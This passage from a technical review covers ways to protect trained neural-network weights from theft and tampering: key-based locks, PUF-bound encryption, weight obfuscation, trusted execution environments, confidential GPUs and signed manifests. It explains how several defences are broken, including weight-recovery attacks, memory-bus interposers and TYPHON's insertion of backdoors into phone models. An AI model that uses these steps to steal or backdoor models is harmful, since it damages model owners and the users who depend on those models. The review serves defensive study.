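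1. The owner runs labelled images through the finished network and calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how fast the error rises as that weight increases.
2. In each layer, the owner picks the weights with the largest gradients, up to a limit such as 20 and never more than 0.1% of the layer.
3. The owner moves each chosen weight by a fixed amount, such as 0.1, in the direction that increases the error. In the 8-bit format used earlier, where one step is 0.01, a weight of 37 would become 47.
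4. The positions and directions of these changes form the key.
5. The device reverses the changes in each layer just before using it and restores them afterwards.

The table shows the accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

| Network | Most weights changed per layer | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 69.75% | 0.70% |
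| ResNet-50 | 30 | 76.13% | 0.44% |
| ResNet-101 | 20 | 77.38% | 0.14% |
| VGG-16 | 30 | 71.59% | 0.82% |

Locking ResNet-101 this way means changing about 2,000 of its roughly 44 million weights, and the key takes up less than 8 KB. Cai and colleagues estimate that unlocking the first layer takes 1 to 4 microseconds, and the device can unlock each later layer while the previous one is running. The main drawback is wear, because each prediction writes to the same memory cells twice. Some of these memories last only a million writes, so they could fail after half a million predictions. The lock therefore suits a device that runs occasionally better than one that runs all day.

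A thief who finds the altered weights needs to retrain only those, because all the others are correct. In *MirageNet* (2026), Zheng, Li and Ding explain how this defeats locks such as NNSplitter, which changes only 0.002% of the weights. If the thief sorts a layer's weights by size, the untouched weights form a smooth curve and the altered ones stand out as clusters. Cai and colleagues made their changes small to avoid such outliers, but did not test whether a thief could retrain the network.

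### Scrambling whole layers with a key from the chip

*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) encrypts every weight of a trained network. It derives a subkey for each weight from one master key and flips the weight's bits wherever the subkey has a 1. It then replaces the result using the S-box, a public table that AES uses to substitute one byte for another. For example, the subkey 10110110 turns the weight 37 into 147, which the S-box replaces with 220. The device reverses both steps to recover 37.

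The right key restores the original accuracy, and wrong keys gave about the same accuracy as guessing. The device decrypts the weights again for every prediction, so that an unlocked model does not stay in memory. This more than doubled the prediction time on the largest network tested, which had 1.25 million parameters.

Deep-Lock needs a safe place to store the master key. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing one by using a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences. Two chips of the same design therefore respond differently to the same input, called a challenge.

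1. The model's provider sends the chip some challenges over a secure channel and records its responses.
2. To deliver a model, the provider encrypts it with one of those responses and sends the chip the matching challenge.
3. The chip feeds the challenge into its PUF to get the key again. An error-correcting code repairs any bits that temperature or voltage has changed.
4. The chip loads and decrypts one layer at a time as it runs the network.

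The encryption first rearranges a layer's weights and then changes their values. A chaotic formula, s → λs(1 − s), determines the new order. With λ = 3.7 and a starting value of 0.3, it produces 0.777, 0.641 and 0.851. Sorting these from smallest to largest puts the second number first, and reordering the weights (0.37, −0.20, 0.05) the same way gives (−0.20, 0.37, 0.05). The software then generates another sequence. It adds each number below 0.5 to the corresponding weight and subtracts the others, so the sequence (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) would turn the weights into (0.00, −0.33, 0.45).

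Pan and colleagues chose this method because it needs less computation than AES, but it has received far less scrutiny. As printed, their formulas reduce many key bits to a single 0 or 1 before calculating each starting value. If their software does the same, a thief has very few starting values to try.

In one experiment, a simple image network scored 99.32% on MNIST without encryption. Encrypting only its first layer, which has 320 of the network's 241,546 parameters, reduced its accuracy to 32.21%. Encrypting any one of the other layers instead reduced it to between 10% and 13%, close to guessing.

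### Training a network that needs a secret

The owner can also train the model to depend on a secret key. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021), MaungMaung and Kiya leave the network's layers unchanged and use a key to transform its input images. The transformations resemble the block scrambling described earlier, but here they protect the model instead of the images. One version inverts about half the values in every four-by-four-pixel block, and an authorised user has to transform new images in the same way.

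Mu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EncryIP*, encrypt the labels instead:

1. The owner encrypts each class with a public key. "Bird" might become the three numbers 4, 9 and 2.
2. The network learns to output these three numbers when it sees a bird.
3. The software randomises the numbers after each prediction, so that birds do not always get the same ones.
4. A customer decrypts the randomised numbers with a secret key to get "bird".

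| Lock | Dataset | Ordinary network | Right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 95.45% | 93.41% | 12.67% |
| Inverted pixel values | ImageNet | 73.70% | 72.63% | 0.68% |
| EncryIP, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 90.30% | 90.94% | 0.75% |
| EncryIP, ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 62.31% | 61.78% | 0.11% |

With inverted images, the strength of the lock depends heavily on the settings. When the blocks were 16 by 16 pixels, the model still reached 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a wrong key, so the lock hardly worked.

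Neither lock makes a training run noticeably longer. EncryIP also lets the owner give each customer a different key after a single run, whereas the watermark and passport methods it was compared with need a separate run for each customer. The owner can include a deliberately malformed label that decrypts differently under each key, which helps to identify whose copy has leaked. But with both locks, the owner has to train the network with the secret, even if it starts from existing weights, as MaungMaung and Kiya's ImageNet network did. Deep-Lock can protect a finished network without further training. *LymphNode* (2026) criticises several other locks for needing full retraining or permanent access to the training data, and Deep-Lock for its delay.

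### Why a low score does not show that the weights are secret

Accuracy without the key shows how well a stolen copy works unchanged, but a thief can also modify it. When Pan and colleagues encrypted only the last layer of their simple network, accuracy fell to 10.12%. Fine-tuning with 600 labelled digits, 1% of the training set, raised it to 81.19%, because the other layers could still recognise strokes and curves and the thief only had to learn which combinations meant which digit.

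The locked weights can be useful even without repair. Cai and colleagues used their locked ResNet-101, which was almost always wrong, to design misleading images. These images cut the original network's accuracy from 77.38% to 60.49%. Images designed with the unlocked weights cut it to 24.39%, so the lock helped, but it had not hidden everything. (Misleading images often work on other networks too, which accounts for some of the damage.)

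EncryIP's score of 0.75% is the most misleading. Mu and colleagues encrypt each class once, as three numbers that stay the same throughout training, so the network itself gives the same answer for every picture of a bird. The software randomises that answer only afterwards. A thief with a copy of the network can skip this step and learn which numbers go with which label by running one correctly classified picture of each class through the network. For the CIFAR-10 model, this takes ten pictures and doesn't require a key.

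The key is also easy to guess. For simplicity, Mu and colleagues set the size of the encryption's number system to the smallest prime that is at least the number of classes, which is 11 for CIFAR-10. A secret key is a pair of numbers from 0 to 10, so there are 121 possible keys. Of these, 11 decrypt correctly, so a random guess has a one in eleven chance of working. The encryption scheme's security proof is meaningless for a number system this small.

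*TT-SEAL* (2026) encrypts parts of a compressed network. It looks for the smallest set of parts to encrypt so that the best substitute a thief can build is at most 3% more accurate than one built with everything encrypted. This is a more useful target than the locked model's own accuracy, which doesn't measure how much the readable weights help the thief.

### A thief with labelled data

Pan and colleagues also gave the thief 10% of the MNIST training set, or 6,000 digits. Fine-tuning then raised the accuracy of the fully encrypted simple network to 96.02%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy reached 80.06%, compared with 91.57% for the original network.

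The encryption may still have worked despite this result. If the scrambled weights are no more useful than random ones, fine-tuning them amounts to training a new network, and 6,000 labelled digits are enough to train a decent one. Pan and colleagues do not report how well a network would perform if trained on the same digits from random weights, so the contribution of the stolen weights is unknown.

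A more informative test used VGG-16, which scored 93.59% on CIFAR-10 before encryption. The thief had only 500 images for fine-tuning, and reached 30.06% accuracy when only the first layer was encrypted and 14.71% when 15 layers were. The readable layers evidently helped the thief, so encrypting more layers is worthwhile even if the model without the key already does no better than guessing before fine-tuning.

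Alam and colleagues report that fine-tuning with 10% of the training data never raised the accuracy of a network locked with Deep-Lock above chance. An earlier locking method had let a thief reach 78.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that much data. But a thief could get well above chance by discarding the stolen weights and training from scratch. The failure of fine-tuning probably shows only that scrambled weights are a bad starting point, since changing the bits of a floating-point number can make it extremely large.

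Fine-tuning also worked against the keyed image transformations. MaungMaung and Kiya's simulated thief reached 83% to 87% accuracy with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of the training set, and 41% to 55% with 1,000. They too give no results for a network trained from scratch. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned with encrypted labels, which shows that the owner can update the model but not whether a thief could fine-tune it with the true labels.

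For a large language model, the amount of computation needed for retraining may itself deter thieves. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) examines a thief who trains ordinary layers to imitate the locked ones. A good imitation took roughly 50 times as much computation as an ordinary fine-tuning run. The true figure is higher, because the imitation was still improving when the experiment ended and a thief would usually lack the text the owner used.

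### A thief with the public base model

Many private models are fine-tuned from public ones, and fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly. A thief can therefore detect a lock by comparing the locked weights with the public originals. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.370 to 0.372 and a lock then moves it to 0.472, the total change is much larger than fine-tuning would usually produce.

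Deep-Lock has a worse problem, which Alam and colleagues do not discuss. Anyone who knows a weight before and after encryption can calculate its subkey, because the S-box is public. In the example above, looking up 220 in the inverse table gives 147, and XORing 147 with the known weight 37 gives the subkey, 10110110. If the owner left the first layers of the public model unchanged, the thief knows thousands of weights. The AES procedure for deriving subkeys can also be run backwards, so with a 128-bit master key, about 16 known bytes in a row should be enough to recover the master key and unlock the whole model.

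Newer schemes disguise entire layers and use protected hardware to correct the results. The disguises that need the least computation rearrange the neurons in a layer and multiply each neuron's weights by a secret number. Suppose a public neuron has the weights (3, 4), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4). Multiplying by 5 gives (15.5, 20), which points in almost the same direction as the public neuron. Their cosine similarity is 0.9999, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The disguised neuron's similarity to another public neuron, (4, −3), is 0.02. An attack called ArrowMatch uses these similarities to put the neurons back in order, then estimates their scales with some labelled data.

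The researchers who published ArrowMatch in 2025 also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each neuron's weights. This changes their directions, but Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, showed that the shared vector leaves a pattern across the layer:

1. The thief uses a standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, to find the direction that the disguised neurons have in common.
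2. The thief removes that direction from the weights.
3. What remains resembles the public model closely enough to match up all the neurons.
4. The thief estimates each neuron's scale and its share of the secret vector, and reconstructs the private weights.

This attack needs only the disguised weights and the public model, with no queries or labelled data. It recovered 99.92% to 100% of the hidden order. The reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points.

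ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it would require solving learning with errors (LWE), the hard problem that homomorphic encryption relies on. Liu and colleagues point out that proving this would require showing that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve LWE, but the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to look like LWE. LWE also needs random masks and independent noise, but in ArrowCloak's equations the quantities that play these two roles both depend on the private weights.

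Liu and colleagues then tried strengthening ArrowCloak by using many secret vectors instead of one. With 512 vectors, the attack still recovered 99.98% of the hidden order in a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. However, the reconstructed model agreed with the original only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The extra vectors therefore protect against this attack, although the protected hardware has to store and compute much more.

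Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness common to seven such schemes. All of them disguise a layer's weights W in some version of the same way:

disguised weights = (W + S + L) × D × Π

S changes a few scattered weights, L adds a combination of a few secret vectors, D rescales the neurons and Π rearranges them. Some schemes change their secrets regularly to stop a thief learning more by watching for longer, but this gives the thief several disguised versions of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues need only four versions to separate L from the rest. They then use the public model to restore the neurons' order and find the scattered changes, and fine-tune the result with at most 1% of the training data. They report that this produces close copies of models protected by the earlier schemes. In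 their classification tests, they count an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy is at most five percentage points below the original's.

Zhou and colleagues propose mixing the weights of different neurons, which on average reduced the copies' accuracy to that of copies made only from the model's answers. They tested this defence only against their original attack, without adapting the attack to it, and do not claim that the defence is secure in general.

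Zheng and colleagues offer another defence, ConvShatter, for image networks. It subtracts a secret combination of random patterns from each filter (a small grid of weights), then adds decoy filters and shuffles everything. They report that copying attacks did no better than guessing. But in the efficient version, every filter in a layer has the same combination P subtracted from it. For two private filters A and B,

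(A − P) − (B − P) = A − B

The secret cancels out, and the thief can look for similar differences between filters in the public model. The decoys and shuffling make this harder, but Liu and colleagues exploited this kind of shared pattern. The paper's claim of 16% less overhead also deserves little weight, because a drafting note beside it shows that the real figure still had to be filled in.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) removes the most influential weights from the model and uses them as the key. The owner can keep fine-tuning those weights without breaking the lock. The paper does not analyse attacks by thieves who know how the owner selects the weights. However, a thief with the public base model could try filling the gaps with that model's weights.

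### A captured key

With MaungMaung and Kiya's method, the device holder can recover the key by comparing an image before and after the transformation to see which values the key inverts. A thief who has only the network and some labelled images can also search for the key by swapping two of its entries at a time and keeping each swap that improves accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this search recovered 37.44% accuracy against the version that inverts values and 80.97% against a version that encrypts about half of them. Encryption makes those values almost meaningless, so the network learns to rely on the rest, and the thief only has to find out which values are unencrypted.

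A PUF prevents someone from copying the encrypted file to a second phone and running it there. It does not limit the damage if a thief extracts the key from the first phone, because the decrypted model can run anywhere. The scheme in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) has a similar limitation. If the disguise multiplies a value by 4, a later layer has to multiply it by 0.25. The scheme might split that 0.25 into two factors of 0.5, storing one in the model file and the other in each user's encrypted credential. Each user has a separate credential, but they all contain the same factor, so one user who extracts it can share it with everyone.

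Some locks derive the key from a hardware fingerprint, which may have so few possible values that a thief can try them all. If the owner encrypts the weights directly with AES, the thief can quickly reject a wrong guess because it produces obvious nonsense. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) recommends transforming the weights before encrypting them, so that wrong guesses also produce plausible weights. The thief then has to run the model and measure its accuracy for each guess, which takes far longer.

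A device holder who can read the chip's memory can copy the weights without the key. The locking schemes of Cai et al. and Pan et al. keep only one layer unlocked at a time, but a single prediction unlocks every layer in turn, so the device holder can save each one as it appears.

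## Decrypting only inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep a device's holder from reading decrypted weights in memory. It is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, often with encrypted memory. Even someone who controls the operating system should be unable to read the data inside. The program in the TEE decrypts the weights and runs the network on unencrypted numbers, so it is far faster than homomorphic encryption.

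### Checking the chip before sending the key

The owner must avoid sending the model's key to an ordinary computer that pretends to be a TEE. A procedure called remote attestation prevents this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the protected program starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit.
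3. The program creates a new key pair inside the TEE. The chip signs a report containing the hash, the new public key and a random number from the owner, which stops anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hash with that of software the owner has inspected.
5. If both checks succeed, the owner encrypts the model's data key with the public key from the report and sends it. Only that TEE can decrypt it.
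6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory.

A server with graphics processors needs a report from the main processor and another from each GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases its session keys only after these reports pass verification. A phone can follow the same order, as in Offline Model Guard, cited by Huang and colleagues, which checks the phone's TEE before sending it the encrypted model.

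Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the inspected program has a bug that writes weights to a log file, its hash will still match.

### Phones, servers and graphics processors

| | Phone TEE | Server processor | Confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Arm TrustZone | Intel TDX | Nvidia H100 and B200 |
| Protected area | A "secure world" beside the normal system | An entire virtual machine | The GPU, together with a protected virtual machine |
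| Encryption | Usually none in main memory | Main memory | Links to the processor and, on servers like the B200 one below, between GPUs |
| Main drawback | Little memory, and difficult access to AI accelerators | Too slow for large models without a GPU | Slower communication |

TrustZone keeps ordinary software out of the secure world's memory, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that the data there is unencrypted. Someone with the device could therefore try a cold boot attack, which reads memory chips before their contents fade. GuardiaNN, one of the systems they review, keeps the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts them only in a small memory on the processor chip.

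Intel TDX encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud provider's software never has. A large model's weights also need protection on their way to the GPU, so Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts the data and commands passing between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU's memory sits in the same package as its processor, which makes it harder to probe than a server's removable memory modules.

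### What confidential GPUs cost

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with protection on and off.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Generating text on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Generating text on one GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| Generating text on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Generating text on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
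| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The poor result with standard software comes mostly from the way the processor sends commands. Each command to the GPU took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test program that imitates a language model, producing one round of tokens took 181 commands, and protection increased the time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. (The extra 12 microseconds per command explain only about 2,200 of the 3,700 lost in the first case. Asad and Grunseid call 12 a minimum, and measured 31 on a group of eight GPUs.)

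Tuning can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. When a model is spread over several GPUs, they have to exchange partial results at every layer, so using fewer GPUs reduces the slowdown. Four GPUs lost half as much speed as eight and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU output. Long prompts with short answers slow down most, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt and have to wait for it. While generating an answer, they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, which hides the delay. Training also involves heavy traffic between GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypting that traffic.

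Loading a model is slower too. The encrypted link to each GPU carries about 10 GB per second, because a single processor core does the encryption. A model quantised to 35 GB takes 3.5 seconds to load, compared with 14 seconds at 16 bits per weight. But quantisation doesn't reduce the number of commands, so if it makes each step faster, the fixed overhead per command takes up a larger share of the time. The four- and eight-GPU results for text generation come from MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights in a 4-bit floating-point format, so overhead can be low even with heavy quantisation.

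Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), three Mozilla researchers, got less favourable results on a rented machine with one H100, a GPU from Nvidia's previous generation. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, they report that protection cut total output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second (15%) for Mistral-7B, and from 994 to 820 (17%) for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. They give the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, protected speed.

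Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. These increases are less serious than they sound, because the test overloaded the server. The paper's figures imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, so the server was finishing roughly 1.5 Mistral requests per second while 10 arrived. Requests spent most of the wait in a queue, which any loss of speed lengthens. With fewer simultaneous requests, the protected Mistral model sometimes produced its first token sooner than the unprotected one.

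The H100 study included no detailed profiling, so the cause could be the older GPU, untuned software or both. Its advice to reserve 15–25% extra capacity is sensible for a company that hasn't tuned its software. The test machine also ran without Secure Boot, which a company protecting real weights would want on because it stops a computer from starting unapproved system software.

### When the model does not fit

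Small devices have traditionally had very little secure memory. *Bident Structure for Neural Network Model Protection* (Lin, Fang and Shi, 2020) cites a 7 MB limit for one TrustZone system and a finding that neural networks ran 50 times slower inside a TEE. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) puts the secure memory of small microcontrollers at tens of kilobytes.

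Research prototypes on phones now do much better. TZ-LLM, which Huang and colleagues review, runs an entire language model inside TrustZone and uses the phone's AI accelerator. The first token takes 5% to 28% longer, and later tokens 1% to 5% longer. But few developers can easily adopt such a system. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that earlier designs for protecting a whole network either ran only on the main processor or required extensive changes to the manufacturers' closed software.

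The alternative is to split the network. The ordinary processor or GPU does most of the multiplications, and the TEE keeps whatever is needed to turn the results into correct answers.

**TSQP**, a 2025 design for 8-bit networks, keeps certain scales in the TEE. Suppose a neuron has integer weights 37 and −20 and inputs 50 and 10. The ordinary processor computes 37 × 50 − 20 × 10 = 1,650. The TEE multiplies this by a secret factor, which combines the scales of the weights, inputs and outputs. If the factor is 0.004, the result is 6.6, which rounds to 7 and goes to the next layer.

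Keeping the factor secret doesn't change the arithmetic, so it can't reduce accuracy by itself. The TEE computes very little, but data must enter and leave it repeatedly, and these crossings can take longer than the multiplication.

According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, an attacker outside the TEE sees only quantised integers. Those integers still reveal how large a neuron's weights are relative to each other. The scaling factor may not stay secret either. If the TEE returned its outputs unmasked, an attacker who saw 30,000 go in and 120 come out would know that the factor was between 0.00398 and 0.00402. A secure version therefore has to mask its outputs as well.

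TSQP also changes the exposed weights to make them look less like those of a public model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues call this effective against model stealing, but ArrowCloak's designers were similarly confident in their disguise before Liu and colleagues broke it.

**MirageNet.** To reverse ConvShatter's disguise while the network runs, Zheng and colleagues keep the secret mixing coefficients, the order of the filters and a set of corrections in the TEE. Each layer then works like this:

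1. The TEE adds a random mask to the input and sends the sum to the GPU.
2. The GPU applies all the disguised filters, shared patterns and decoys.
3. The TEE adds back the missing patterns, subtracts the effect of the mask and restores the right order.

For example, if an input is 5, the mask is 20 and a weight is 3, the GPU computes 3 × 25 = 75. The TEE subtracts 3 × 20 = 60, which it calculated beforehand, to get 15.

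Accuracy was identical to two decimal places for all four image networks on all three datasets. Speed was measured only on AlexNet, an old and simple network. It processed 5,860 images per second on CIFAR-10 and 5,543 on CIFAR-100, which is 73% and 69% of the baseline. GroupCover, an earlier scheme, reached 57% and 55%. The baseline already used a TEE and a GPU, so the loss compared with an unprotected GPU could be greater.

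Zheng and colleagues measured how much the exposed weights help a thief by comparing copies made with those weights to copies made only from the model's answers. Without protection, the copies made with the weights were 2.6 times as accurate. The ratio was 1.14 with GroupCover and 0.56 with ConvShatter. A ratio below 1 means that the disguised weights misled the simulated thief, but a real thief could ignore them and use only the answers, so a disguise can at best make the weights useless to the thief.

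The mask may be a weak point. As printed, the procedure draws a new mask for every input but subtracts a correction calculated from one fixed mask, which gives the right answer only if the mask never changes. Keeping the mask fixed is the same mistake as reusing a nonce, because it exposes the differences between inputs. With a mask of 20, for example, inputs of 5 and 8 reach the GPU as 25 and 28, which still differ by 3. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, attack this kind of shortcut in language models.

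Other schemes disguise only a few weights, but these can stand out, as NNSplitter's did. Song, Xiong and Sun (2026), in *DistShield*, used the clusters this disguise creates to recover over 97% of the protected models' performance, without any queries or training. Their own method avoids creating these clusters and hides only 0.013% of the weights, adding 11% to the computing time inside the TEE. It too depends on thieves being unable to tell which weights are false.

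TEESlice, from *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), takes a safer approach by deciding on the split before training. The weights of a public model stay outside the TEE, and training puts everything private into small additional pieces inside the TEE. A thief who copies the exposed weights gets only what was already public. The paper reports the same protection as running the whole network in the TEE, with less than a tenth of the overhead. However, an owner with a finished model would have to retrain it in this form.

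### Encrypting weights on the memory bus

A phone's AI accelerator has some internal memory, but a large network also needs the separate memory chips. Someone holding the device can attach probes to the bus, the wires between the accelerator and those chips, and record the weights as they pass. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (Goldstein, Patil and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of ResNet-50, whose weights take up 98 MB. Tesla's self-driving chip, a large one, had 32 MB of internal memory. At 8 bits per weight the network would need about 23 MB, which would fit, but the chip also has to store images and intermediate results.

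Goldstein and colleagues propose encrypting everything that leaves the chip with a temporary key that stays on it. The accelerator decrypts the weights as they return. Because a network uses its layers in a fixed order, the chip can fetch and decrypt the next weights early to avoid waiting.

The encryption has to keep up with the memory, which could already deliver more than 80 gigabits per second at the time. A fast AES-GCM circuit reached about 150 gigabits per second but took up a lot of space on the chip. For cheaper devices, Goldstein and colleagues suggest PRINCE, a lightweight cipher whose circuit is 14 to 16 times smaller than one for AES. PRINCE alone doesn't provide the tag that lets AES-GCM detect changes. Neither cipher hides which addresses the accelerator reads, and these can reveal the sizes of the layers. Goldstein and colleagues did not build or time their proposed design.

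### Probes inside a server

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that read or manipulated the encrypted memory of server TEEs. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

Battering RAM uses a board costing about $50. The board works normally while the server starts, then redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can replace new ciphertexts with old ones. The attack worked against Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE, and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines as TDX does. WireTap and TEE.fail instead record memory traffic, with equipment costing less than $1,000. WireTap attacked SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5 and to TDX and SEV-SNP.

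The recording attacks work because these processors encrypt memory without a fresh nonce. The same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can learn which ciphertexts stand for which values. Both attacks recovered a chip's attestation key this way. With that key, an attacker can sign a report for a fake TEE on an unprotected computer. The model's owner would find the signature valid and send the key that decrypts the weights.

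An attacker has to open the server, fit the board and control the machine's system software. A remote hacker can't do this, but a dishonest data-centre employee might, and so could the cloud company itself. An attacker who wants to forge reports can also use their own server to fool an owner who doesn't check where the machine is.

Intel and AMD both responded that these products aren't meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable engineering limit, but it is easy to miss in descriptions of the technology. Asad and Grunseid, for example, say that confidential computing keeps out even someone with physical access, although they say that their study assumes the security rather than testing it.

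### Trusting a chip or trusting mathematics

Homomorphic encryption keeps the secret key off the server, so an interposer would record only ciphertexts that the server's owner already has access to. The client must trust that lattice problems remain hard, that the software uses suitable settings, and that nobody mishandles the key or the decrypted results. A TEE's user must trust the chip's design, the manufacturer to protect its signing keys, the program running inside the TEE, and everyone who can open the server.

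A mathematical breakthrough could expose every homomorphic ciphertext that a server has ever stored, and no update could undo that. A flaw in a TEE, by contrast, may affect only one chip model, and the manufacturer can sometimes fix it with an update, though adding fresh nonces to memory encryption would probably require new chips.

A TEE provides evidence of what the server ran, which Bel-0 and other systems using homomorphic encryption alone do not. Its signed report can include a hash of the weights, so the user can check which model produced the answer, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key.

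## Detecting tampering with data and weights

Keeping data or weights secret does not stop an attacker from changing them. Many kinds of encryption are malleable, meaning someone without the key can alter a ciphertext and predict how the decrypted contents will change.

### Changes made without the key

The toy homomorphic ciphertext hid the number 3 in b = 789. If the server adds 128, b becomes 917. The key holder subtracts 400 to remove the mask and divides the remaining 517 by 128, which gives 4.04 and rounds to 4. The server has raised the hidden number by one without learning what it was. A homomorphic scheme can't simply prevent this, because its purpose is to let the server compute on hidden numbers.

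Data encrypted with AES in counter mode, the bit-stream method described earlier, is just as easy to alter. For instance, flipping the sign bit of an encrypted 8-bit weight of 5 makes it decrypt to −123.

Disk encryption often uses XTS, a mode that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. Flipping one bit of the ciphertext garbles the whole block when it is decrypted, and that block may hold sixteen 8-bit weights or thirty-two 4-bit ones. The attacker can't choose the new values, and a 4-bit weight can't leave its range of −8 to 7. But the file also contains scales, often stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers, and a garbled scale can make all the weights that depend on it thousands of times too large. XTS also doesn't use a fresh nonce for each write, so an attacker can replace a block with an older copy of it, which will decrypt correctly.

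### Tags, signatures and version numbers

Authentication tags detect all these changes to a stored file except its replacement with an older copy. With AES-GCM, a 35 GB model split into 64 MB chunks needs 547 tags of 16 bytes, less than 9 KB in total. The decryption time given earlier includes checking these tags.

Each authentication tag covers only one chunk. If all the chunks share a key, an attacker can swap two layers of the same size, along with their tags, without detection, unless each tag also covers the chunk's position. Anyone who can decrypt the model has the key, so any customer could alter the model and compute valid new tags.

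A digital signature prevents this, because customers have only the public key. The owner lists the hash of every relevant file in a manifest and signs the list. An unsigned hash stored beside the file is useless, since an attacker can replace both. The manifest should cover the training data, the training and conversion code, the quantised file, and everything the model needs in use. An attacker who swaps "fracture" and "no fracture" in the file that names the classes reverses every diagnosis without changing a weight. In their survey of phone apps, Huang and colleagues describe a real attack of this type, which altered the code that resizes, rotates or colour-corrects images before they reach the model.

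A valid signature doesn't show that a file is current. Suppose version 3 of the detector misses wrist fractures and version 4 fixes this. An attacker who kept version 3 can put it back, and its signature will still be valid. To prevent this rollback, the owner includes a version number in the manifest, and the device refuses anything older than the newest version it has accepted. The device has to store that number where the attacker can't reset it, such as a hardware counter that only goes up. A phone that was offline when version 4 came out will still accept version 3, so the owner may also want to add an expiry date.

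Hashing takes the most time. At 2 GB per second, a realistic speed for one processor core, a 35 GB file takes 17.5 seconds, or less if several cores share the work. The signature adds a few kilobytes and a fraction of a second.

Downloading a model from a cloud server just to check it would be wasteful. Cao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving and verifiable convolution neural network inference and training in cloud computing*, have the owner compute authenticators for the weights before uploading them. A simplified version shows the idea:

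1. The owner picks a secret multiplier, 7, and secret offsets, 3 and 5. The weights 37 and −20 get the authenticators 7 × 37 + 3 = 262 and 7 × (−20) + 5 = −135.
2. To check the server, the owner sends random numbers, such as 2 and 3.
3. The server combines the weights into 2 × 37 + 3 × (−20) = 14, and the authenticators into 2 × 262 + 3 × (−135) = 119.
4. The owner checks that 7 × 14 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 119.

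The server's reply is two numbers, whatever the model's size. In the full scheme, users can run the check too, and the server masks its replies so that users can't work out the weights from them. Schemes like this often test only a random sample of the weights to save time. Sampling 300 of 10,000 blocks has a 95% chance of detecting damage if 1% of all the blocks are damaged, but only a 3% chance if a single block is.

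### Models rewritten on phones

Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, a 2026 attack that rewrites models stored on phones. Mobile AI software normally treats a model as read-only, so TYPHON rebuilds it in an editable form. It then calculates new values for selected weights without training. The attack can make the model less accurate, or add a backdoor that leaves the answers to ordinary inputs intact. The hardest part is finding the few weights that control the behaviour the attacker wants to change.

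*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) alters models in a similar way, but to add watermarks that help owners recognise stolen copies. It worked on 81% of 403 apps from Google Play. It failed on apps that resisted repackaging or used an unfamiliar method of decryption, so these measures do obstruct tampering.

Measuring accuracy is a poor way to detect tampering. *MalModel*, a 2026 paper, describes how to hide malware in the weights of a model that runs on a phone. Accuracy fell by as little as 0.35%, and the scanning service VirusTotal detected none of the malware.

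MMGuard, another system in Huang and colleagues' survey, checks a model's hash when an Android app starts and stops the app if the hash is wrong. It could protect 37 of 43 apps automatically and added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up time, an increase of 50% to 69%. Most users would tolerate that delay. The greater weakness is that the check is part of the app, so an attacker who repackages the app can remove it.

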